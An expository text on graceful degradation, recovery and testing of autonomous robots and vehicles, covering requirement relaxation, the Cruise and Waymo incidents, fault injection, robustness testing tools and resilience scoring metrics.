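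Each requirement is written in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. The designer sets a preferred version and a minimal one. For example, when visibility falls below 20 metres, the vehicle must be within 10 metres of the pipeline within 5 seconds in the preferred version, or 15 seconds in the minimal one. The thrusters should provide more than 100 newtons, but the designer will accept anything above 50. A requirement cannot be relaxed beyond its minimal version, so the designer still decides in advance how much degradation to tolerate.

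To compare versions, the software uses a measure called *robustness*. (The word has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere.) For a requirement that thrust always stay above a threshold, it is the smallest difference between the measured thrust and the threshold, and it is negative if the vehicle breaks the requirement. If thrust is 110 newtons and then 80, the robustness is 80 − 100 = −20 against the original threshold. Against a relaxed threshold of 70, it is 80 − 70 = 10. The degree of weakening is the difference:

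10 − (−20) = 30.

When something goes wrong, an optimiser looks for the smallest weakening of the requirements that would let the vehicle satisfy them, together with the actions that would do so. When conditions improve, it looks for the greatest strengthening. It uses a model of how the vehicle moves to predict the results of actions.

In principle, the vehicle should degrade when its surroundings could behave in a way that defeats every possible response. Checking this continually would take too much computing time, so Chu and Garlan use designated events as triggers, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility. These triggers can miss unexpected problems. If a fishing net slowed the vehicle without producing any of the designated events, the software would not relax any requirements.

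Over 100 randomly generated set-ups, the vehicle inspected 86.10 metres of pipeline on average, against 49.63 metres for an existing framework that uses fixed responses. The standard deviations were 36.68 and 23.30 metres. The standard error of the difference, treating the two sets of runs as independent, is

√(36.68²/100 + 23.30²/100) ≈ 4.3 metres,

so a gap of 36 metres is very unlikely to be chance. Chu and Garlan note that their results vary more between runs. That is true in metres, but as a share of the average their spread is slightly smaller (43 per cent against 47).

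This result is promising, but it comes from one simulated vehicle and disturbances the designers had chosen. The calculations added an average of 0.35 seconds to a half-second control cycle, which leaves little time for more complicated requirements. The optimiser failed to find a solution in fewer than 2 per cent of adaptation cycles, so the vehicle would still need a simple fallback. Chu and Garlan also consider the method poorly suited to safety-critical requirements such as collision avoidance, which should not be negotiated. A sensible design might relax the delivery time in this way and leave collision avoidance to run-time assurance.

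How a requirement is weakened also matters. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) compares removing requirements with rewriting them in a weaker form, in specifications from which software can automatically generate a controller. If the delivery robot can't arrive within an hour, extending the time limit to two hours gives up much less than removing it, which would permit delivery next week.

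### Ways of recovering

Recovery can matter as much as the original failure. In the model that Shaw uses to introduce a degraded state, recovery is less likely than failure. Suppose a working robot has a 1 per cent chance each hour of entering a degraded mode, and a degraded robot has a 0.5 per cent chance each hour of returning to normal. Ignoring complete failures, the long-run share of time it spends degraded is

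0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) = two-thirds.

Doubling the chance of recovery would reduce the share of time spent in degraded mode to a half, as would halving the chance of degrading. A mode designed for emergencies can therefore become the normal way of operating, and engineers should test it accordingly.

The simplest way to recover is to try again. This works for short-lived problems, such as a radio message lost under a bridge. If the cause persists, repeated attempts waste time and may do harm, as when spinning wheels dig deeper into mud. Designers usually limit the number of attempts and then have the system try something different, such as planning another route.

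A system can also change its own configuration. The van's driving software consists of modules that the system can switch on and off separately, so a redundant module can replace a failed one. As Ariane 5 showed, a replacement helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original.

Spacecraft often need to survive until people on the ground can work out what went wrong. Hawkins and colleagues describe satellites that may be out of contact for long periods and must handle a loss of power or orientation on their own. In a *safe mode*, a satellite points its solar panels at the sun and its antenna at the ground, and listens for commands. It may stop all scientific work, but it keeps the functions needed for recovery.

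This rule helps decide what to give up first. A delivery robot that uses the last of its battery to reach a customer's door may complete the delivery but then be unable to call for someone to collect it. Keeping enough charge to send its position would make recovery much easier. The spacecraft version of the rule also depends on having time. A satellite in a stable orbit can usually wait for hours, but Ingenuity's last flight lasted only about half a minute.

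Other robots have recovered by learning. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 gaits, found in simulation before any damage. They then damaged the robot, for instance by removing a leg. The robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, and used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits. It typically found a working gait within two minutes, without first diagnosing the damage.

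This demonstration was important because nobody had to write a contingency plan for each type of damage. But the robot had to be able to fail a few times safely. A bad gait on a laboratory floor wastes a few seconds, while one on a kerb beside traffic could send the robot into the path of a lorry. Learned recovery also changes the system's behaviour after approval, whereas conventional certification assumes that behaviour stays the same. Engineers could restrict the trials to gaits that pass a monitor's checks, though the monitor's model of the robot may be wrong once a leg is missing.

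Somebody must also decide when a system has recovered enough to return to full operation. Returning too early can cause another failure, so restoring a function should usually require stronger evidence than restricting it. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a vehicle passing a stationary car on a motorway. A remote operator lowers the vehicle's speed, then restores full autonomy once it has passed the car. A person can reasonably make this decision when only one vehicle is waiting.

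### The Cruise collision, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres beneath it before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with the US road safety regulator that November. Its collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After some kinds of collision, the software had the car pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary in a case like this.

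Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor scrape on a busy street, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it is safe only if the path to the kerb is clear, including the space under the car, and the software has interpreted the collision correctly. On 2 October neither condition was met. The car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a state that its designers considered safer.

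The sequence of events was unusual, but the street was ordinary, and a list of operating conditions that included city streets at night would have covered it. A fallback that depends on classifying a collision correctly is vulnerable to any collision that doesn't resemble the expected types.

A more cautious rule would allow a car to move after a crash only if it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or close by. This would leave more cars standing in traffic after harmless scrapes, but that seems reasonable if it avoids injuries like these. A person trapped under a stationary car still needs help quickly, so the fallback also has to include calling emergency services and letting them move or disable the car.

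### The Waymo stoppages, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. According to Waymo's account, published a few days later, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe to proceed. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the cars waited for answers.

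When one car meets a broken signal, asking for confirmation is cautious and has little downside. But it depends on somebody answering soon, and therefore on few other cars asking at the same time. During the power cut, many cars asked at once.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and 20 remote workers who take 30 seconds over each request. They can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If a moving car normally asks once every five hours, the fleet makes about 200 requests an hour and hardly anyone waits. In a power cut, suppose each moving car asks four times an hour. If all the cars kept moving, they would make 4,000 requests an hour, which is more than the workers can answer. Stalled cars don't make new requests, so the fleet settles where

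4 × number of moving cars = 2,400.

That leaves 600 cars moving and 400 stalled, each waiting about ten minutes (400 ÷ 2,400 hours). These numbers are invented, not Waymo's, but they show how a fleet can go from almost no delay to hundreds of blocked lanes without a fault in any car.

One event affected all the cars, and they ran the same software, so their failures were not independent. Stopped cars can also block other vehicles, including ambulances and fire engines, so the harm from a hundred stopped cars may be much more than a hundred times the harm from one. A safety analysis of a single vehicle would miss this. The York guidance covers how one autonomous system interacts with others, but explicitly leaves out the further safety questions that arise when several systems work together.

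The way a company organises its remote operators can make it harder to cope when many vehicles need help at once. Aniculaesei and colleagues suggest dividing a control centre's territory into areas, with one operator supervising each. This normally works well because each operator knows the local streets. In a local power cut, though, every affected vehicle may request help from the same operator while operators elsewhere have little to do. Sharing requests across the centre would help, but a city-wide event could still overwhelm it.

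Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests for human checks, but it also removes some of those checks when junctions are more dangerous than usual. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the checks catch a mistake. Waymo can estimate this from its records of ordinary broken signals, although traffic may behave differently in a power cut.

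Other remedies apply to the whole fleet rather than to a single car. A company can stop accepting new trips early in an emergency, direct cars to side streets before they get stuck, or limit how many may wait on one road. The town with the burst main might need a similar rule if it had thirty delivery robots, because that many parked on the nearest dry pavement would force wheelchair users into the road, while one would be only a minor obstruction. The dispatcher could prevent this by keeping most of the robots at the depot until the water drained.

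## How behaviour in unforeseen conditions is tested and scored

A delivery company can learn how its robots cope with unforeseen conditions by deliberately creating problems, which is faster than waiting for an event such as a burst water main. Its engineers can feed the software invalid data, disable a component, search a simulator for conditions in which performance collapses, or change the surroundings without warning the developers.

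When engineers test a robot in conditions that its specification omits, no written requirement states the expected result. A thrust reverser's controller, by contrast, passes or fails each test because every test comes from such a requirement. The robot's result is usually a matter of degree, such as half the normal speed for ten minutes, and a bad result doesn't breach the specification. Engineers mostly use these results to compare designs or decide what to fix.

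### Invalid and extreme inputs

*Robustness testing* usually means testing with invalid inputs or stressful conditions. The inputs may come from faulty software as well as from the environment, so the term covers more than robustness in the LAAS sense. Ballista, a Carnegie Mellon University tool, automates such tests. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) used it on POSIX, a standard set of functions that programs call for operating system services such as opening a file.

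Ballista uses a short list of valid and exceptional values for each type of data that the tested functions accept. The list for whole numbers includes 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the computer can store. Ballista calls each function with every combination of the listed values for its inputs. The function that reads from a file takes a file, a memory area and a length, which have 13, 15 and 16 listed values, so it gets 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. Twenty lists were enough for 233 functions, because the tests depend only on what type of data a function accepts, not on what the function is for.

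The lists of test values include valid ones because one exceptional value can hide the effect of another. On several systems, the function that writes to a file accepts a length of zero even if its other arguments are invalid, so a tester will see it crash on an invalid memory address only if the length is valid.

Ballista requires only that each function not crash or hang, so a function passes even if it accepts invalid input and reports success. Kropp and colleagues call this a silent failure, and they could not detect it without detailed information about each function.

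They tested ten operating systems, with up to 92,658 tests on each. Between 42 and 63 per cent of the functions failed at least one test. The average failure rate per function ranged from 10 per cent on AIX to 23 per cent on QNX. They averaged by function because those with many inputs get far more tests than the rest and would dominate a simple total. The choice affects which system looks better, as the published counts for two of them show:

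| | AIX 4.1 | Irix 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 64,009 | 91,470 |
| Tests failed | 11,572 | 15,086 |
| Share of all tests failed | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| Average failure rate per function | 9.99% | 12.62% |
| Functions that crashed the whole computer | 0 | 1 |

Irix does better when scored by the share of all tests, while AIX does better when scored by the average per function. Neither percentage includes the Irix function that crashed the whole computer, because the testers had trouble keeping records across a crash. That function might matter more than either percentage to someone choosing software for a spacecraft.

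These percentages are also not failure rates in normal operation, because they treat every listed value as equally likely, whereas a working program may hardly ever pass an invalid address. Kropp and colleagues say they do not aim to predict those rates.

### Robustness tests on robots

Standardised tests for unmanned vehicles concentrate on physical characteristics such as mobility, endurance and operating temperature, according to *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center. The centre's engineers adapted Ballista's approach to robot software in a tool called ASTAA. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes five years of using ASTAA on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and uncrewed vehicles for land, sea and air.

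ASTAA tests a robot while it is running by changing the messages between its parts. Many faults appear only when the robot has started up, is in a particular mode and is getting feedback from its own movements, so calling one function with one bad value while the robot is idle reveals little. A test on the delivery robot might replace the speed in every wheel message between the 40th and 42nd second and leave all other messages unchanged. The robot keeps driving and reacting, so its software is in a realistic state when it receives the bad value.

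One robot tested with ASTAA compared its speed with a limit. ASTAA set the speed to NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers produce for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the software never detected that the robot was over the limit, and the robot kept accelerating. Another vehicle exceeded its limit only in reverse, because its software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

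Ballista requires only that software not crash or hang, so it would not catch a robot that speeds up indefinitely. ASTAA adds *safety invariants*, conditions that must hold whatever the input. For example, the robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. Crashes and hangs revealed about 69 per cent of them, but many of the systems had no written safety requirements to check. In one system that did, 64 per cent of the bugs broke a safety requirement without causing a crash or hang.

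About 42 per cent of the bugs needed only one bad value in one message field, which resembles the finding that failures in conventional software involve few factors. However, Hutchison and colleagues add that many bugs also required particular values in other fields, often 10 to 14 in all, and that ordinary operation had already supplied most of them. Counted this way, the bugs involve far more than six interacting variables, which NIST's researchers give as the most anyone has reported. The two groups may be counting differently, but the result suggests that testers who build every input from scratch could miss faults that a single bad value would trigger during normal driving.

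Simple checks would have prevented 98 of the 112 bugs that could be classified. Checks on single values would have prevented 58 of them, and checks that values agree with each other the other 40. This is useful advice for programmers, but the result is partly a product of the method, since injecting invalid values is bound to find bugs that a check for invalid values would prevent. Another limitation is that most of the systems were prototypes.

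The main limitation of robustness tests for behaviour outside the specification is that unforeseen situations often produce valid data. The tests can show what happens when flood water corrupts a wheel sensor's readings, but not whether the robot will mistake the water for pavement, because a camera image of brown water contains no invalid values.

### Injected faults and failure paths

Ballista and ASTAA are forms of *fault injection*, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault and observe the response. They can also inject hardware faults, for instance by switching off a camera or flipping a bit in memory. The problem is choosing which faults to inject and when.

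*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes DriveFI, a tool that selects faults to inject into self-driving software during testing. Its developers listed 98,400 possible faults, which would take 68 days to simulate at one minute each. DriveFI instead uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the software's variables influence one another, to estimate what the vehicle would have done if a given value had been wrong at a given moment. In under four hours it identified 561 faults, about 0.6 per cent of the list, as having the greatest effect on safety.

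DriveFI's developers linked 460 faults to 68 driving scenes, about seven per scene. This suggests that danger depends at least as much on the situation as on the fault. An error in the measured distance to the car in front may be harmless in light traffic but cause a crash in heavy traffic. Injecting faults only in easy conditions would therefore make a system look more fault tolerant than it is. DriveFI uses a statistical model to select faults, so it could miss a fault whose effects the model represents badly.

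*Failure path testing*, described in the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, follows a sequence of events instead of a single fault. Testers write down a path that could lead to failure, starting from conditions such as an invalid command, a lost or slow network, a shortage of memory, or two processes using the same data at once. They create those conditions and check that the system reports the error, logs it, retries or switches to a fallback, and reduces its functions in a controlled way. They automate the test and repeat it after every change to the code.

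For the delivery robot, one path might begin with a blocked street. The robot asks an operator for help, gets no answer and tries again. The reply to the first request then arrives while the robot is already turning round. Each step is ordinary, and the robot would probably pass a test of any single one. According to the guidebook, complex systems have too many paths to map, and simulating some of them requires special equipment.

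Software can explore every path through a system if the system is small enough. Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006), in *Safety and Dependability Analysis of Self-Adaptive Systems*, modelled a factory cell in which three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot carries all three tools but uses one at a time. A broken drill halts a conventional cell until somebody repairs it, but in the adaptive cell the robots can swap tasks, and the carts carrying workpieces change their routes to match.

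A conventional safety analysis would count the broken drill as causing a failure in both cells. Güdemann and colleagues count a set of faults as critical only if it can make the cell fail permanently. By that standard, the adaptive cell survives any two broken tools, because three robots with seven working tools can always cover the three tasks. Three broken tools can stop it, for instance if all of them are drills. The improvement assumes that the software always finds a working arrangement when one exists, since Güdemann and colleagues specified that ability in their model instead of implementing it. The analysis also treats a one-second recovery and a one-day recovery as equally good.

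### Searching for the edge of good performance

Engineers can use a program to find the conditions in which a system starts to perform badly. The Department of Defense recommends two kinds of search for simulations. *Outlier detection* finds results far from the rest. If a thousand simulated trips along one street take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute, a 17-minute trip is five standard deviations above the mean and worth examining. *Boundary search* finds where results change fastest, because small errors in the simulation or the sensors have the largest effect there.

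Suppose a delivery robot can drive through shallow water but starts to fail at some depth below 12.8 centimetres. Testing every millimetre would take well over a hundred runs. A search that repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range finds the depth to within a millimetre in seven runs, because 2⁷ = 128. This method assumes that there is only one boundary and that the same depth always gives the same result. A robot with a learned vision system might cope at two centimetres, fail at three because of a reflection, and cope again at four. Search tools therefore also test some regions that look safe.

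Testers can randomise the simulator to get more varied conditions. *Automatic domain randomisation*, which developers first used to train learned systems, varies both the surroundings (light, weather, terrain) and the robot itself (sensor noise, weak motors), producing combinations that nobody would have written by hand. Testers still have to set the ranges, and according to the guidebook, setting realistic ones takes expertise.

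Boundary search is most useful for choosing which expensive field tests to run. The company will learn more from ten runs in a real water tank, under conditions near the predicted boundary, than from ten on a dry street where every simulated run succeeded.

### Novelty without warning

In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme that tried to prevent developers from preparing software agents for the kinds of problems they would face in testing. Teams built agents for the ordinary version of a task, such as a board game or a simulated balancing problem. Other teams prepared changes to the objects, rules or physics and kept them secret. In a trial, an agent worked through ordinary episodes until a lasting change was introduced at a point the agent could not know in advance.

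Evaluators scored detection and performance separately. An agent earned credit for detection only if it raised no alarm before the change and at least one afterwards, so even rare false alarms could lower its score. If the delivery robot makes 20 ordinary deliveries before the town changes something, and has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, its chance of raising none is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent. It would therefore earn full credit for detection in only about 82 per cent of trials, even if it always noticed the change.

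In some trials, the evaluators told the agent that a change had happened, so that they could measure its ability to respond to a change separately from its ability to detect one. In an ordinary test, a robot that copes badly with a flood may have failed to notice the water, or it may have noticed and had no good plan. The first problem calls for better sensors or detectors, and the second for better planning.

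Keeping the changes secret from developers makes these trials a fairer test of surprise than most, but once developers have seen a change they can prepare for it, so next year's trial needs new ones. People also design the changes, so the trials cover only what those people could imagine. A game is convenient because its rules define what counts as a change and its score shows how well the agent did, whereas a public pavement has no such rules or score.

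More recent evaluations of physical systems have mostly altered the surroundings in ways the researchers chose and announced. Dario and colleagues tested a runway detector in artificial fog, and it kept about 89 per cent of its normal accuracy in the heaviest fog. The SAFECAST experiments changed a real robot arm's objects, tasks and lighting, but scored only how well a monitor predicted failure. Both evaluations measured the accuracy of one component, without tracking how much function the aircraft or the arm lost during a disturbance and how much it regained.

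### Measuring prevention, response and recovery

Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, propose a way of doing this for ships that sail without a crew. They separate a disturbance, such as a storm or a rope round the propeller, from a disruption, which is the loss of function that may follow. Disturbances will always happen, but a ship can sometimes avoid the disruption. They then measure three things:

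- **Prevention** is how much less often a disturbance leads to a disruption of a given size.
- **Response** is how much of the loss the ship avoids once a disruption has begun. The best response keeps the lowest point as high as possible.
- **Recovery** is how much function returns and how fast.

Suppose engineers expose two versions of the delivery robot to the same 50 disturbances. The old version loses function in 20 of them and the new one in 5, a 75 per cent reduction. When the old version loses function, it typically slows to 60 per cent of its normal speed and recovers in five minutes. The new version stops completely and takes half an hour to recover. The new version therefore looks better if engineers count only how often function is lost, but much worse if they study only the disrupted runs. Some of the difference in those runs may arise because the five remaining disturbances are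 the hardest, so a fair comparison would use both versions' results on those same five.

Conventional reliability analysis often uses a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures into the probability of a system failure. Gorman and Payne object that this treats a failure's probability and severity as separate, whereas an autonomous ship's reactions affect both. If a ship detects a fouled propeller early and slows down, it reduces the chance of losing its engine and limits the damage if the engine fails. Their article is a proposal without an experiment, so it doesn't show how hard it is to measure these effects at sea.

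They also list five resources that a system uses to stay in control or regain it: time, knowledge, readiness, material and energy. Testers should probably record how much of each remains at the end of a run. A robot that gets back to full speed with 5 per cent of its battery left has recovered once but lacks the energy to do so again.

### Two runs with the same score

People who compare many runs usually want a single number. One common choice is the area under the curve of function over time:

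*R* = (1/*T*) ∫ *Q*(*t*)/*Q*₀ d*t*, with the integral running from 0 to *T*.

*Q*(*t*) is the level of function at time *t*, *Q*₀ is the baseline, and *T* is the length of the run. A system that stays at its baseline throughout scores 1, and one that does nothing scores 0.

In run A, a system works at 100 per cent for 10 minutes. A disturbance cuts it to 40 per cent for 10 minutes, after which it climbs steadily to 80 per cent over 20 minutes and stays there for the last 20. The climb averages 60 per cent, so

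*R* = (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.8) ÷ 60 = (10 + 4 + 12 + 16) ÷ 60 = 42/60 = 0.70.

In run B, the system works at 100 per cent for 10 minutes, does nothing for 18, and then works at 100 per cent for 32:

*R* = (10 × 1 + 18 × 0 + 32 × 1) ÷ 60 = 42/60 = 0.70.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Area score *R* | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest level | 40% | 0% |
| Time from disturbance to final level | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
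| Final level | 80% | 100% |

If *Q* is the speed of a delivery robot, the equal scores are reasonable. Both robots cover 70 per cent of the normal distance in the hour, and a customer waiting for a book has little reason to prefer one to the other.

Suppose *Q* is the pumping rate of a leaking crewless ship, and water comes in at 30 per cent of the pump's full capacity. In run A the pump never drops below 40 per cent, so it always keeps up. In run B the ship takes on water for 18 minutes, accumulating as much as the pump could clear in 18 × 0.3 = 5.4 minutes at full power. If the ship can hold only as much as the pump clears in four minutes at full power, it sinks before the last 32 minutes of run B. The area score treats function at one moment as making up for function lost at another, which doesn't hold for a leaking ship. Testers therefore have to report the lowest level of function separately,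 preferably with the time spent below the level the task needs.

Safety violations should be reported separately for a similar reason. If the robot in run A kept moving only by driving along a cycle lane, where it knocked somebody over, *R* would still be 0.70. Subtracting a penalty doesn't solve the problem, because with a penalty of 0.05 per collision, a robot could offset hitting a pedestrian by finishing its delivery three minutes sooner. The number of violations should instead appear beside the number of runs. The number of runs matters because, by the 3/*n* rule, fifty disturbed runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate as high as about 6 per cent.

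The length of the run, *T*, can change which system scores higher. If testers stop after 28 minutes, run A scores 0.64 and run B scores 0.36. If both systems hold their final level for a second hour, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.85. Testers should choose *T* to suit the mission and fix it before they see any results. Two hours would make sense for a ship but not for a drone that can fly for 25 minutes.

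Averaging over runs can mislead too. If a robot keeps full speed in half of its flood runs and stops completely in the other half, the average curve sits at 50 per cent and looks like a controlled reduction in speed, even though no single run showed one. Plotting the individual curves takes more space, but it prevents this mistake.

### The choice of baseline

Gorman and Payne describe two possible baselines: what a system could do when new and what its task requires. The gap between them is spare capacity, which shrinks as the system ages.

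With the as-new level as *Q*₀, runs A and B tie. Suppose instead that the mission needs only 80 per cent of that level, and that testers give no credit for exceeding it. Run A now counts as 50 per cent during its worst 10 minutes, averages 75 per cent during the climb, and counts as 100 per cent from then on:

*R* = (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.75 + 20 × 1) ÷ 60 = 50/60 ≈ 0.83.

Run B stays at 0.70, so changing the baseline makes run A the better one. The required level is the more sensible baseline for a known mission, since losing capacity that isn't needed harms nobody. For an unforeseen mission, nobody has yet decided what is required, but the as-new level at least gives testers a fixed reference.

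A third possible baseline is the system's own performance just before the disturbance. This excludes the effect of ageing from the result, but it can make a poor system score well. A robot that completes 90 per cent of its deliveries on dry days and 60 per cent in floods keeps two-thirds of its performance. Another that completes 40 per cent on dry days and 36 per cent in floods keeps nine-tenths, although it is worse in both conditions. Publishing the raw figures with the ratio avoids this problem.

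Comparing two controllers only under disturbance shows which one does better, but not how much performance either one loses. Chu and Garlan's pipeline inspections have this limitation because they include no run in clear water.

### Scoring without a specified answer

The testers must choose *Q* to use the formula. Outside the specification, where no requirement defines good behaviour, their choice largely determines what counts as good. If *Q* is the delivery robot's rate of progress towards the address, a robot that soaks its parcel in the flood scores close to 1, while one that takes the dry detour scores badly. The testers may not have noticed that this choice of *Q* rewards speed and ignores whether the parcel stays dry.

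One response is to score the whole mission instead of measuring a rate. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) does this with a simulator in which a vehicle on an underwater tourism mission suffers faults and attacks. It scores each tour and lists separately the tours that the vehicle recovered. For the insulin run, a mission score could be the share of doses that arrive cool enough to use and before the patient needs them. A robot that parks safely on high ground would then score zero, which seems right for the patient. Readers also need the number of violations, because this robot would have none, which matters to pedestrians.

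When even the goal is unclear, people have to judge after the run whether the system gave acceptable service. Several judges could watch recordings without knowing which design they show, and give their verdicts before discussing them. If four out of five accept a detour, for example, the testers can report that figure. A split verdict probably means that customers and pedestrians would disagree too. Judges who know how a run ended tend to rate lucky choices more favourably, so it helps to stop the recording at the moment of decision and ask for a verdict then, and again at the end.

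Judging takes too long for testers to do it for a hundred thousand simulated runs. As a compromise, they can check safety invariants automatically in every run and have judges assess only a random sample and the outliers.

### From the simulator to the street

Most of these tests are easiest to run in simulation, and some, such as injecting a braking fault into a car among pedestrians, would be reckless anywhere else. But a simulated score depends on how accurate the simulator is, and engineers have the least data for checking the simulator outside the specified conditions. They may have modelled wheel grip on wet pavement well because the robot drives on it every week, but guessed at how the robot floats.

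Engineers can check a simulator against the real robot at a few points. If boundary search predicts that the robot will fail in four centimetres of water, they can run it in a tank at three, four and five centimetres. If it fails at three, they should distrust every simulated score that involves water, including the good ones. If the results agree, that supports using the simulator for still water but is only weak evidence that it is accurate for flowing water.

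The Department of Defense suggests that run-time assurance, in which a monitor can take over from the robot, can make it possible to try riskier conditions in field tests. Testers then have to include the monitor's takeovers in the results. If a robot finishes ten flooded runs because the monitor stopped it at the kerb each time, those runs show that the monitor works. Testers can fairly score the robot and monitor together if the product will be sold with the same monitor, but if only the test vehicle has it, each takeover should count as a failure of the robot.

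Physical runs are also hard to repeat, because small variations in timing and surroundings can make a robot behave differently even when its messages are changed in identical ways. Hutchison and colleagues therefore have ASTAA log every message, altered or not, so that engineers can replay a failed run. Replay works for a component that only turns inputs into outputs, but not in the same way for a robot steering by feedback, because a different steering command would have led to different camera images, and the log contains only the original ones.

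During a field trial on a flooded street, a passer-by may well carry a stranded robot to dry ground, after which it completes its delivery. The area score would show a short loss of performance and a full recovery, and the testers would have to decide whether to credit the robot with a recovery that depended on human help.

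## Whether good behaviour under surprise is evidence of dependability

A delivery robot that has coped with a flood, a film crew and a fallen tree seems more trustworthy than one that has only met clear pavements. Most people would say the same of a ship's captain. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot behaved acceptably in situations for which nobody had prepared it.
2. Those situations resemble future surprises in the ways that matter.
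3. Its behaviour came from causes that will persist.
4. People can therefore rely on it in further surprises.

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, the military testing specialists Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) compare a machine with a human trainee. They consider consistently appropriate responses to unforeseen situations an important part of the evidence that either has really learned. Their paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

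Good outcomes under surprise cannot by themselves show that a robot is dependable. SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to claims about how a system will perform. In the model, a general rule called a warrant must connect the data to the claim. Here the data are the robot's good outcomes, and the warrant is that future surprises will be similar to past ones and that the causes of the good outcomes will last. If the warrant is false, more good outcomes do not strengthen the claim.

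### Surprises that somebody foresaw

A planned event can fairly test how a robot handles surprise if the developers did not prepare the robot for it, even if other people had thought of it. This weakens the objection that no planned test can contain a real surprise because the tester has foreseen the event. For example, water companies deal with burst mains every week, but if the robot's developers never considered them, a street flood that the tester plans in secret is as fair a test as one that nobody imagined.

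A more serious problem is that developers can tune a system to the test. If they know the test includes water, for example, they can add a water detector and pass, which shows only that they can solve a problem they were told about. Independent evaluators can withhold the details, as they did in DARPA's novelty programme, but they then need new surprises for each round.

Evaluators could also freeze a copy of the software, wait six months, and then test it on reconstructions of the strangest incidents that other operators logged in that time. The developers could not have tuned the frozen copy to those incidents. This would be slow, and the incidents would still come from places where robots already work.

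Developers may not know which situations they have prepared a learned component for. If they trained the robot's vision network on millions of street photographs, some probably showed floods. Good behaviour in a flood would then be evidence of broad training data, which is useful, but weaker evidence that the robot can cope with something absent from the data.

### Whether past surprises resemble future ones

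Future surprises can't be sampled fairly because nobody has a list of them. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) reject statistical sampling as a solution because the relevant distributions are probably unknown, even when there is no adversary.

The choice of surprises can matter more than the quality of the robot. Suppose the robot copes with 95 per cent of blocked routes and 40 per cent of floods. If blocked routes make up 70 per cent of the test, it scores

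0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785.

If floods make up 70 per cent, the robot scores 0.565. Both figures are correct, but nobody knows which mix of surprises is closer to what the robot will meet. Testers can at least report a score for each kind of surprise, so that a town on a flood plain can check the one for floods, although this doesn't help with kinds that the test left out.

To judge whether two surprises are alike, we also need some idea of what the system responds to. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that learns to drive in a region where the ground usually rises at the edge of the road. The car may use the rise to find the edge. Testers will see it keep to the road and conclude that it detects road edges, but on a cliff road, where the ground falls away, it will drive off the edge.

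Suppose testers think it equally likely that the car responds to the edge itself or to the rise. On ordinary roads both explanations predict the same results, so the probability stays at 50 per cent however many tests the car passes. On a cliff road, suppose the car stays on the road 99 per cent of the time if it responds to the edge and 1 per cent of the time if it responds to the rise. A single pass there (in simulation, preferably) raises the probability that it responds to the edge to

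(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

One well-chosen surprise can therefore be worth more than a thousand that don't separate the explanations.

Porter and colleagues argue that if a system does well in a way that testers did not predict, this should reduce their confidence in their predictions as much as an unexpected failure would, because it shows that they have misunderstood what drives the system's decisions. Operators can plan around predictable failures, for instance by keeping a car that fails in fog at home on foggy days, but they cannot plan around a success that nobody can explain. This seems right as a point about extrapolation, though an unexplained success is still better news than an unexplained crash.

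### Survivors and lenient judges

Some systems have good records under surprise because they were lucky. Suppose 64 companies each build a robot that has an even chance of coping with any given surprise. After five surprises, about two robots (64 ÷ 2⁵) will have a perfect record, and their makers will probably advertise it. Each still has only an even chance of coping with the sixth. A fleet's records are skewed in a similar way, because a robot destroyed by a flood makes no more deliveries and its log may be lost.

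Evaluators can reduce this bias by registering every system and every planned run in advance, then counting withdrawals as failures. Records of everyday operation may also have the opposite bias, omitting many successes. When a robot steers round a film crew without trouble, nobody may notice that anything unusual happened, whereas a robot stuck in a flood will probably prompt an inquiry.

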